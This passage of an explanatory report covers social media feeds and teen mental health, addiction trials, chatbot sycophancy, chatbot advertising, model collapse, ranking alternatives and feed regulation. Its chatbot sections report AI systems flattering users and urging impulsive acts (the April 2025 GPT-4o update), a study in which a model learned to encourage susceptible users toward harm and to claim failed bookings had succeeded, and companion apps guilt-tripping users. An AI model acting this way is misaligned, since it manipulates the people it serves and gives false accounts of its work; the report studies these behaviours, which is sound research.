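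Audits show that feeds can respond in this way. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) used manual and automated tests of TikTok accounts registered as French teenagers. After the accounts signalled an interest in sadness or mental health problems, TikTok recommended depressive content to them. But test accounts cannot show how many real teenagers behave like this, how often boredom or a friend's message breaks the loop, or whether the videos make anyone feel worse.

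Data from real users help show how common the pattern is. Reuters reported in October 2025 on an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers. Content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what Instagram showed to those who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, compared with 3.3% for the others. The loop would produce this difference, but the same difference would appear if the content made teenagers feel bad or if unhappy teenagers sought it out.

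In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), Yang, Mousavi and colleagues match TikTok users' survey answers about addiction with records of their activity on the app. Repeating such surveys with the same people could show whether distress usually rises before or after the feed changes.

### The dispute over adolescents

Depression, self-harm and suicide have increased among American teenagers since about 2012. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause, partly because the increase began as both became common. Haidt also argues that the harm is collective, because if a whole class socialises online, a teenager who quits is left alone. He concludes that experiments on individuals will understate the benefit of everyone leaving.

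Critics, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, reply that the average association is small. In a 2019 analysis of data on more than 350,000 adolescents, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equal to a correlation of about 0.06. If half of teenagers were heavy users and 10% of all teenagers were depressed, a correlation of that size would mean that about 12% of heavy users and 8% of light users were depressed. Haidt and Twenge object that such analyses combine social media with television and games, and that the association is stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

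Correlations also don't show which thing causes the other. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* makes this point about a study of adolescents, since feeling low may lead to more scrolling. The same problem affects research on short videos. Brown (2025) criticises the alarm over a review of 71 studies that linked short videos to poorer attention and more stress. Tang (2026), a meta-analysis of research on short videos and mental health, calls for experiments or studies that follow people over time to establish causes.

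The causal studies make it hard to dismiss the harm as mere correlation, but the effects they measure are modest. Leaving Facebook improved adults' emotional state by 0.060 SD, whereas one index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. Braghieri and colleagues' estimate for whole colleges, 0.085 SD, is not much larger than the 0.060 SD for individuals who left, which is some evidence against the idea that collective effects are far larger than individual ones. But the college students used the Facebook of 2005 on computers, not phones, and none of the causal studies included younger teenagers.

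A better test would randomly assign school year groups either to have every pupil leave social media for several months or to have only a few pupils leave. If the harm is mainly collective, pupils should benefit much more when everyone leaves. If heavy use is mainly a result of unhappiness, neither group should improve much. If a minority suffers most of the harm, the average gain would be small, but pupils identified beforehand as vulnerable should gain a lot. Another group could keep their accounts without personalisation, which would separate its effect from that of social media as a whole.

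### Trials over addictive design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages in the case of a young woman known as K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. According to Allcott and colleagues, hers was the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial. Focusing on the platforms' design helped her get around their immunity under Section 230.

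K.G.M.'s lawyer showed jurors internal Google documents that compared some of the company's products to a casino, and messages in which a Meta employee likened Instagram to a drug and its staff to "pushers". This is damaging evidence of what employees thought, but it doesn't show what caused one person's illness. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties had other causes, including her family life. Google argued that YouTube was a streaming service, not social media.

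Reuters reported in November 2025, citing filings in lawsuits against Meta, that people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 Meta study, Project Mercury, felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried the result, while Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Larger deactivation experiments found effects in the same direction.

A jury in such a case decides whether a product harmed one person, so it can find harm even if the average effect is small. Its verdict also does not separate the effect of personalised ranking from that of the other features in dispute.

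Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the March 2026 verdict against the two companies. Meta has appealed, challenging the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later, in mid-July. In a separate case in March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case concerned child safety, Meta's public statements about it, and the design of its platforms.

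## Chatbots and AI-generated content

A chatbot can adapt to one person much as a feed does, and its developer can train it on how people respond. The main difference is that a feed chooses among existing items, while a chatbot writes a new one for the person asking.

| Step | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Collects existing posts | Has no fixed pool |
| Using the person's record | Draws on clicks, viewing time and follows | Draws on the conversation and on saved notes about the user |
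| Producing the result | Scores the posts and sorts them | Writes a reply of the kind that training rewarded |
| Recording the response | Logs likes, replies and viewing time | Logs ratings, follow-up questions and return visits |
| Learning | Updates the history and retrains the model | Updates the notes, while the developer retrains the model or picks between versions |

A recommender system that ranks posts can only show people what others have already written, but a chatbot can write something new for one person in seconds, such as a flattering account of their quarrel with their sister. Chatbots are also harder for outsiders to study than public posts, because usually only the user sees the replies.

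A chatbot's memory can create a feature loop, in which only the system's record of the person changes. Suppose someone asks for vegan recipes because a friend is coming to dinner, and the chatbot saves a note that the user is vegan. The chatbot then suggests only vegan dishes, the user asks follow-up questions about them, and the note looks increasingly accurate even though the user still eats meat.

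### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to its GPT-4o model went wrong. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

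The weights on the signals matter here, as they do in X's ranking formula. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. But the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Before the launch, a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). The company went ahead because users had responded well, finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, since it measured users' approval, which the update had trained the model to win. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when trial results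 are good.

### Learning whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to encourage those users and to give the others sensible advice.

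The model learned this behaviour even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. Users' descriptions hinted at their character, but the result also held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. If a model behaves harmfully in 90% of its conversations with 2% of users, and everyone talks to it equally often, a random check will find harm in only 1.8% of conversations. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

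Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations often helped, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In a booking task, a model trained without the filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, while one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

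The simulation assumed that some people reward harmful replies, so it cannot show how many real users do. But it shows that a chatbot can exploit people without planning far ahead, because the simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns.

### Flattery and memory in 2026

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, all chosen because readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

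Personalisation can make this worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, which suggests that developers can largely avoid it.

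The users were invented and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so these figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Companies have since released newer models. Other tests found similar results, with exceptions. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that chatbots with more sophisticated memory tended to over-personalise more, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout.

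Human raters may contribute to chatbots' flattery, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that they only weakly preferred agreeable replies. In three collections of human judgements, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one, and much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. Automated judges can also encourage flattery. When the researchers had an AI write a grading guide for "supportiveness", the guide rewarded replies that validated the user's views.

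### What flattery does to people

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. They were also 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. The experiment had no neutral chatbot or group that had no chat, so it cannot show how much of these differences came from flattery and how much from criticism.

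In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a comparison group that did not chat, and found a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants made decisions, such as how to invest or give money away, after saying which way they leaned. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without it, apparently because the chatbot also gave them useful information. Making the chatbot more flattering weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than not chatting.

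The two results are compatible because facts can help someone choose an investment, but a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel has few independent facts to offer.

The studies also differ on whether the market rewards flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. People may like flattery only up to a point, so a company that follows their ratings might stop at a moderate level. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend towards more sycophancy across 102 other models.

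Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them seems to offer little protection against its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people a flattering chatbot and showed some of them a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It did not clearly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, although a small benefit remains possible.

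### Dependence and companions

In one part of their research, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. By the end, those who used a flattering version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used a neutral version, but spent no less time with others. Flattery had these effects even though the chatbot retained nothing from one conversation to the next.

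Evidence on companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use predicts less human interaction and, through that, lower well-being, though unhappy people may also be more likely to seek them out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

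The same paper describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five of them responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something, which increased engagement. Autoplay in a feed also encourages users to stay, but a companion app can tailor its appeal to the conversation.

### Advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief said ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is about $2.50 a year per weekly user, though the holiday rate may not last.

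In ChatGPT's ad system, a language model works out what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and an auction then helps decide which ads appear (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Someone who spends ten minutes explaining their bad back, small flat and tight budget reveals much more than someone who types "mattress" into a search engine.

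When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that the ads would not influence answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that separate systems choose the ads and write the replies. This separation makes it easier to keep ads from influencing answers, although its stated purpose is to stop a slow ad system from delaying replies.

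Keeping ads separate from answers does not remove every commercial incentive to steer conversations. If OpenAI chose between two versions of ChatGPT by revenue, the one that steered more conversations towards shopping could win even if no ad had influenced any answer. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) notes that ads support the free version, so users do get something in return.

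Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant in many countries to personalise posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram, so a chat about hiking can change what someone sees in their feed. Meta says it does not use topics such as health, religion or politics to choose ads.

### Agents that buy things

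Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can buy things for a user as well as recommend them. The company behind an agent can face the same conflict of interest as a shop that earns more from worse-value headphones. A user who delegates the choice may never see a better deal that they might have noticed by comparing products themselves.

OpenAI addressed this conflict when it introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025. It said sellers would pay a fee on each sale, but the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT could rank them partly by whether they used OpenAI's checkout. This may be convenient for the buyer, but it also favours sellers who pay OpenAI.

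People notice a bad purchase more easily than a slightly worse feed, so the risk of losing users may protect people better when an agent shops for them. But Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it could gain from letting advertisers influence Muse, though this is not evidence that it does. Researchers could test for such influence by giving agents identical requests and varying only whether the seller pays the platform.

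### Model collapse

AI-generated text also affects later models, because developers train them partly on material from the web. Model collapse is the degradation that can follow when models learn from the output of earlier models. Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one text in 100 is in a rare dialect, and a model learns to reproduce that share exactly. If the next model trains on 100 texts from the first, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them is in the dialect. The next model then cannot learn the dialect, and neither can any model trained only on its output.

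Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a paper released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when each generation's training data included 10% of the original human data.

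Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that human text does not disappear when AI text appears. They used a simple statistical model to compare what happens when each generation's data replaces the earlier data and when it is added to the earlier data. After ten generations, the error was ten times its original size when data was replaced, but about 1.55 times when it accumulated. With accumulation, the error would never exceed about 1.64 times its original size, however many generations followed. They found a similar difference in experiments with language and image models.

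Mixing in human data therefore prevents runaway collapse, but AI text can still do harm. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that, in a related mathematical setting, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These results assume that synthetic data is used indiscriminately, whereas developers can select and check it. AI systems continued to improve through 2026, so collapse has not halted progress. Rare styles and views could still be becoming harder to find, because a model can get better at mathematics while its prose becomes more uniform.

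### Feeds of generated video

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing such videos. Sora passed a million downloads in less than five days, even though new users needed an invitation. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

Downloads measure how many people tried the app, not how many kept watching. The closure is weak evidence that the app was unpopular, because generating video is expensive and a company might close even a popular app. The low number of streams for AI-generated music on Deezer is also a poor guide, because Vibes and Sora recommended generated material and Deezer did not.

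Both services mainly ranked clips that other users had requested, so they worked more like ordinary feeds than like chatbots. A service that generated a new clip for each viewer could respond to every pause or swipe by changing the next video itself, without waiting for a creator to notice what was popular.

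## Alternative ranking goals, user controls and regulation

The most direct remedy for the faults of engagement-based ranking is to add signals other than engagement to the score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where 18 people from large platforms and research institutions compared what they knew about this approach.

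### Quality scores and surveys

A quality score rates an item the same way for every viewer, for example by estimating how likely a post is to be clickbait. Using such a score makes the system rely less on engagement. It also gives creators less reason to post clickbait, because those posts reach fewer people.

Facebook tested these scores by leaving some out of the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. YouTube also saw an early effect reverse when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would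 probably have favoured the clickbait and the tabloid videos.

Quality scores have drawbacks. Many of the workshop's participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially posts about politics and health, so a platform that ranks by quality often loses some engagement at first. Someone also has to define quality, and a score that favours well-known news organisations could hide good work by a small publisher.

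Surveys avoid part of that problem by asking users whether a particular post was worth their time. Platforms can survey users at random, so the answers don't over-represent the small groups who do most of the liking and replying. Few people answer, so platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. One reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

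Even weak predictions of whether users will find a post worth their time can change a ranking. In this report's first example, with weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a recipe scored 0.20 and an insult 0.54. Suppose users call half of all posts worth their time. If a well-calibrated model's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with users' answers, they typically differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points, so the model might predict 60% for the recipe and 40% for the insult. If the platform adds this probability to the score with a weight of 2, the recipe scores 0.20 + 1.20 = 1.40 and the insult 0.54 + 0.80 = 1.34. The recipe now ranks first, but any weight below 1.7 would leave the insult ahead, and a large weight also increases the effect of the model's mistakes.

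Cunningham and colleagues find that ranking changes can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Bridging ranks items higher when people who usually disagree both approve of them. This gives people less reason to post things that appeal only to their own side, because more approval from that side adds little to an item's score.

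The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are. *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced the method under the feature's original name. It predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's tendency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater's tendency is how generously that person usually rates notes. The system receives no information about anyone's politics. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings, so people who tend to rate notes alike get similar viewpoint values. X then uses only the note's quality value to decide its status. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if its quality is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Anything in between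 "needs more ratings".

In the invented example below, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean is 0.3, every rater is equally generous, and each rater's viewpoint is either −1 or +1.

| Note | Raters at −1 | Raters at +1 | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 90, all say helpful | 10, none say helpful | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
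| Bridging | 50, of whom 80% say helpful | 50, of whom 80% say helpful | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the one-sided note, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at −1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for raters at +1, matching their votes. The note's viewpoint explains most of its support, so its quality is only 0.2. The bridging note has a lower average rating, but only its quality can explain why both sides like it, so X would publish it. Another 900 helpful ratings from the first side would not change the one-sided note's score. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that outsiders can check such decisions because X publishes the code and data.

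The table leaves out a penalty that pulls every estimate towards zero. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty affects a note's quality estimate as much as starting the note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero quality. A note whose quality would settle at 0.5 needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.45 needs about 72. The penalty stops a few lucky or coordinated votes from publishing a note, but it also delays good notes while the posts they are attached to spread. Roughly 530,000 notes met every core requirement except quality, though many of them may have deserved to fail on it.

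The system also measures disagreement along only one dimension. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X represents each viewpoint with a single number to avoid overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern). If that number mostly reflects left and right, a note about a religious minority could win approval from both left-wing and right-wing members of the majority even though the minority objects to it.

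Some evidence suggests that agreement across viewpoints is a sign of quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 Facebook study in which comments that politically diverse audiences engaged with tended to be more respectful than comments with a like-minded audience. The experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues, which included rankings based on bridging, found a small fall in polarisation. But people rate notes for helpfulness, whereas in a feed the easiest way to please both sides may be to post apolitical content, such as pictures of cats. A platform could apply bridging only to political posts, but it would still risk hiding justified complaints that most people would prefer not to hear.

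### Three posts can change a belief

Jason Burton and colleagues compared bridging with other rankings in an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six political and social topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading feeds of three posts.

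The feeds ranked posts in five ways: at random, by engagement of any kind, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, and by expected improvement in the group's accuracy. Ranking by approval from the reader's own side produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, although readers rated those posts as more insightful. Ranking by approval from both sides, known as bridging, increased agreement on some topics. The ranking designed for accuracy made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did.

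The experiment shows that the choice of posts alone can change beliefs, since everything else stayed the same. It measured beliefs right after people read the posts, so the changes may not last. The ranking that did worst was cruder than a real feed, because it was designed to select posts that one political side liked. The accuracy ranking would be hard to use in practice, because platforms seldom have the right answers in advance.

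If people find a misleading feed insightful, surveys asking whether its posts were worth their time won't reveal the problem.

### Resets and other controls

Controls such as "not interested" and "mute" act on the feature loop by letting people correct the system's record of them. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use such controls, but that the choices of those few agree well with quality scores and survey answers. Some controls may also have no effect. Stray and colleagues cite research finding that placebo controls can make users more satisfied, and other research finding that users failed to notice even large effects of working controls.

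TikTok and Instagram let people reset their recommendations, but afterwards the system still responds to what they watch in the same way. In the earlier example of a teenager whose feed went from 5% to 46% sad videos in four days, a reset would return the share to 5%. If the teenager then watched as before, it would be back at 46% four days later. A limit on how many similar videos the system can show in a row would do more, because it would keep working without any action by the user.

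### What a default decides

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that in 2026, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may make people like them. Either way, a platform that weights users by hours of use will find more support for algorithmic feeds than a pollster who counts each person equally.

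Preferences have little effect if people keep the default feed. Suppose the national figures apply to a platform's users, the other 28% have no preference, and only 5% of people who dislike the default change it.

| Starting feed | Users with a chronological feed | Users with a ranked feed | Users with the feed they like less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 2.3% | 97.7% | 43.7% |
| Chronological | 98.7% | 1.3% | 24.7% |
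| Users must choose, and those with no preference split evenly | 60% | 40% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the outcome depends almost entirely on the default, so the fact that most people keep a ranked feed is poor evidence that they want one. The 5% figure is invented, and switching can be more common. In the 2023 experiment on X, 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed.

Defaults also matter because of interference. In the earlier invented example of hostile posts, taking one person off the ranked feed saved that person 4 minutes a day, while taking everyone off it saved each person 10. Making the chronological feed the default would therefore save nearly everyone about 10 minutes a day, whereas offering it as an option that few people choose would save only those few about 4 minutes each.

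Chronological feeds reduce how much people use platforms. In the 2020 Meta experiments, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Chronological feeds can also be worse for users, who saw more content from untrustworthy sources in the Meta experiments. A feed limited to followed accounts also makes it harder for new creators to find an audience.

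### Feeds from outside providers

On open networks such as Bluesky, outside providers can run their own rankings. When someone opens a provider's feed, the app gets a list of posts from the provider and displays them. Users can change their ranking without losing their followers, which reduces the platform's power to impose a feed designed to increase its own revenue.

Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, free software that will let people create and use such feeds on Bluesky and other apps that use the same protocol. Feed providers still have to pay for computing, and those that sell advertising could end up pursuing engagement too. Providers also need data about their users if they want to personalise their feeds.

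A market of feeds gives people what they choose, which may not be good for everyone else. People might pick feeds that favour their own politics, like the stated-preference feed that Milli and colleagues simulated, which mainly removed posts by the other side.

### Would platforms change without being told to?

The commercial case for change is that pursuing engagement is short-sighted even for a company that cares only about profit. The Facebook and YouTube results suggest that better content can keep people coming back. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team argues against assuming that every platform has already found the best available balance between business and society. Its own rankings support this only on X, where time spent increased.

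Meta and other platforms have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but engage less when they get one (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). This is true, and it explains why a company would hesitate to offer such feeds, but lower engagement doesn't mean that users are worse off.

Most platforms already give quality scores substantial weight, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so companies probably adopt the profitable changes. The changes they leave out are more likely to be ones that benefit other people. A calmer political climate benefits everyone in a country, including people who use a rival app, but a platform that helps create one gains very little. Burton and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary for this reason.

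### The European Union's cases against TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the personalised feed after they had chosen one without profiling.

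The Act also makes the largest platforms responsible for risks. As Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains, Article 34 requires them to assess the risks that their systems create, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has issued a series of preliminary findings:

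- In February 2026, it found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations were addictive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok calling the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".
- In July, it made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission told Meta to disable both features or risk a fine.
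- On 6 November, it found that TikTok had done too little about "rabbit holes" in its For You feed, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It was concerned about repeated videos on sadness, isolation and body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

The companies can contest these findings before the Commission reaches a decision. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion.

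The November case targets the loop in which watching sad videos brings more of them. The platform's duty is to assess and reduce a risk, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a particular video made a particular teenager ill. But the process is slow, as the Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that lasting change needs clear, binding rules on design.

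### Australia's choice of feed

Australia's parliament passed a "digital duty of care" on 25 November 2026. The government's plan, set out in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), requires platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose between personalised recommendations and posts from accounts they follow. News reports often describe the law as a move to chronological defaults rather than a prompted choice. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that choosing followed accounts doesn't determine the order of the posts, so a platform could still rank them by predicted engagement.

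A user's chosen feed should still be there at the next visit, which makes it more useful than a "Following" tab that the app switches away from overnight. The details depend on rules that the minister has yet to make. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred personalised feeds to be off by default. In the table above, a required choice gives more people the feed they prefer than either default does. That advantage depends on the prompt's design, because a large button for the personalised feed and a small link for the other would recreate the old default.

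The wider duty requires platforms to find and reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm. It takes effect in a year, and individuals will be able to sue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A University of Technology Sydney commentary on the draft (UTS, 2026) criticises the duty as narrower than the EU's because it is unlikely to cover risks to elections or media freedom.

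### Feeds for minors in the United States

California's SB 976 bars platforms from using algorithms to recommend posts to people under 18 without a parent's consent. Minors can still search and see posts from accounts they follow. New York passed a similar law in 2024.

The court dispute is over whether the First Amendment protects a personalised feed as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts by its own standards. It did not decide whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In August 2026, a federal judge refused requests by Google, TikTok and Meta to block California's law (MediaPost's *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says* (2026)). He called such feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests (Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds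 law* (2026)).

That description fits a score made only of predicted clicks better than it fits real feeds. X's formula, for example, uses weights that the company chose, lowers the scores of repeated authors and filters out spam. The more a platform ranks by its own idea of quality, the stronger its claim that the ranking is speech, so the ruling may give the most protection to the feeds that rely least on engagement.

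The judge refused again later that month, and in September the companies asked an appeals court to step in (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026)). States have also won a case about access to social media as a whole, with the Sixth Circuit appeals court upholding Ohio's restrictions on minors in June 2026. Masnick's *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling* (2026) criticises the decision for relying on horror stories and ignoring evidence that the picture is more complicated.

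### Liability for recommendations

US courts disagree about whether Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, also covers decisions to recommend those posts. In 2019, the Second Circuit held that the law protected Facebook's recommendations. In 2024, the Third Circuit allowed a lawsuit against TikTok over a "blackout challenge" video that the platform had recommended to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting the challenge. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 but decided the case on other grounds.

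In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit said that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not give immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A company may therefore have to go through an expensive trial before it can appeal, as in the addiction cases now before juries.

Platforms' arguments under the First Amendment and Section 230 are in tension. If a feed is the company's own speech, the First Amendment makes it harder for a state to regulate, but the company will find it harder to claim under Section 230 that it only passed on someone else's words. The reverse is true if the feed only reflects what others say. Platforms answer that a newspaper choosing which letters to print is both expressing itself and publishing other people's words, and that Congress meant to protect that kind of choice online.

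Liability would change the platform's incentives directly. Suppose a platform earns half a cent each time it shows a video of a dangerous stunt, one showing in 100 million leads to a death, and a court awards $10 million for each death. The expected cost is 10 cents per showing, so the platform would stop recommending the video. But the platform cannot reliably identify every such video, and it might also stop recommending similar videos, such as a warning about the stunt.

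### Objections to regulating feeds

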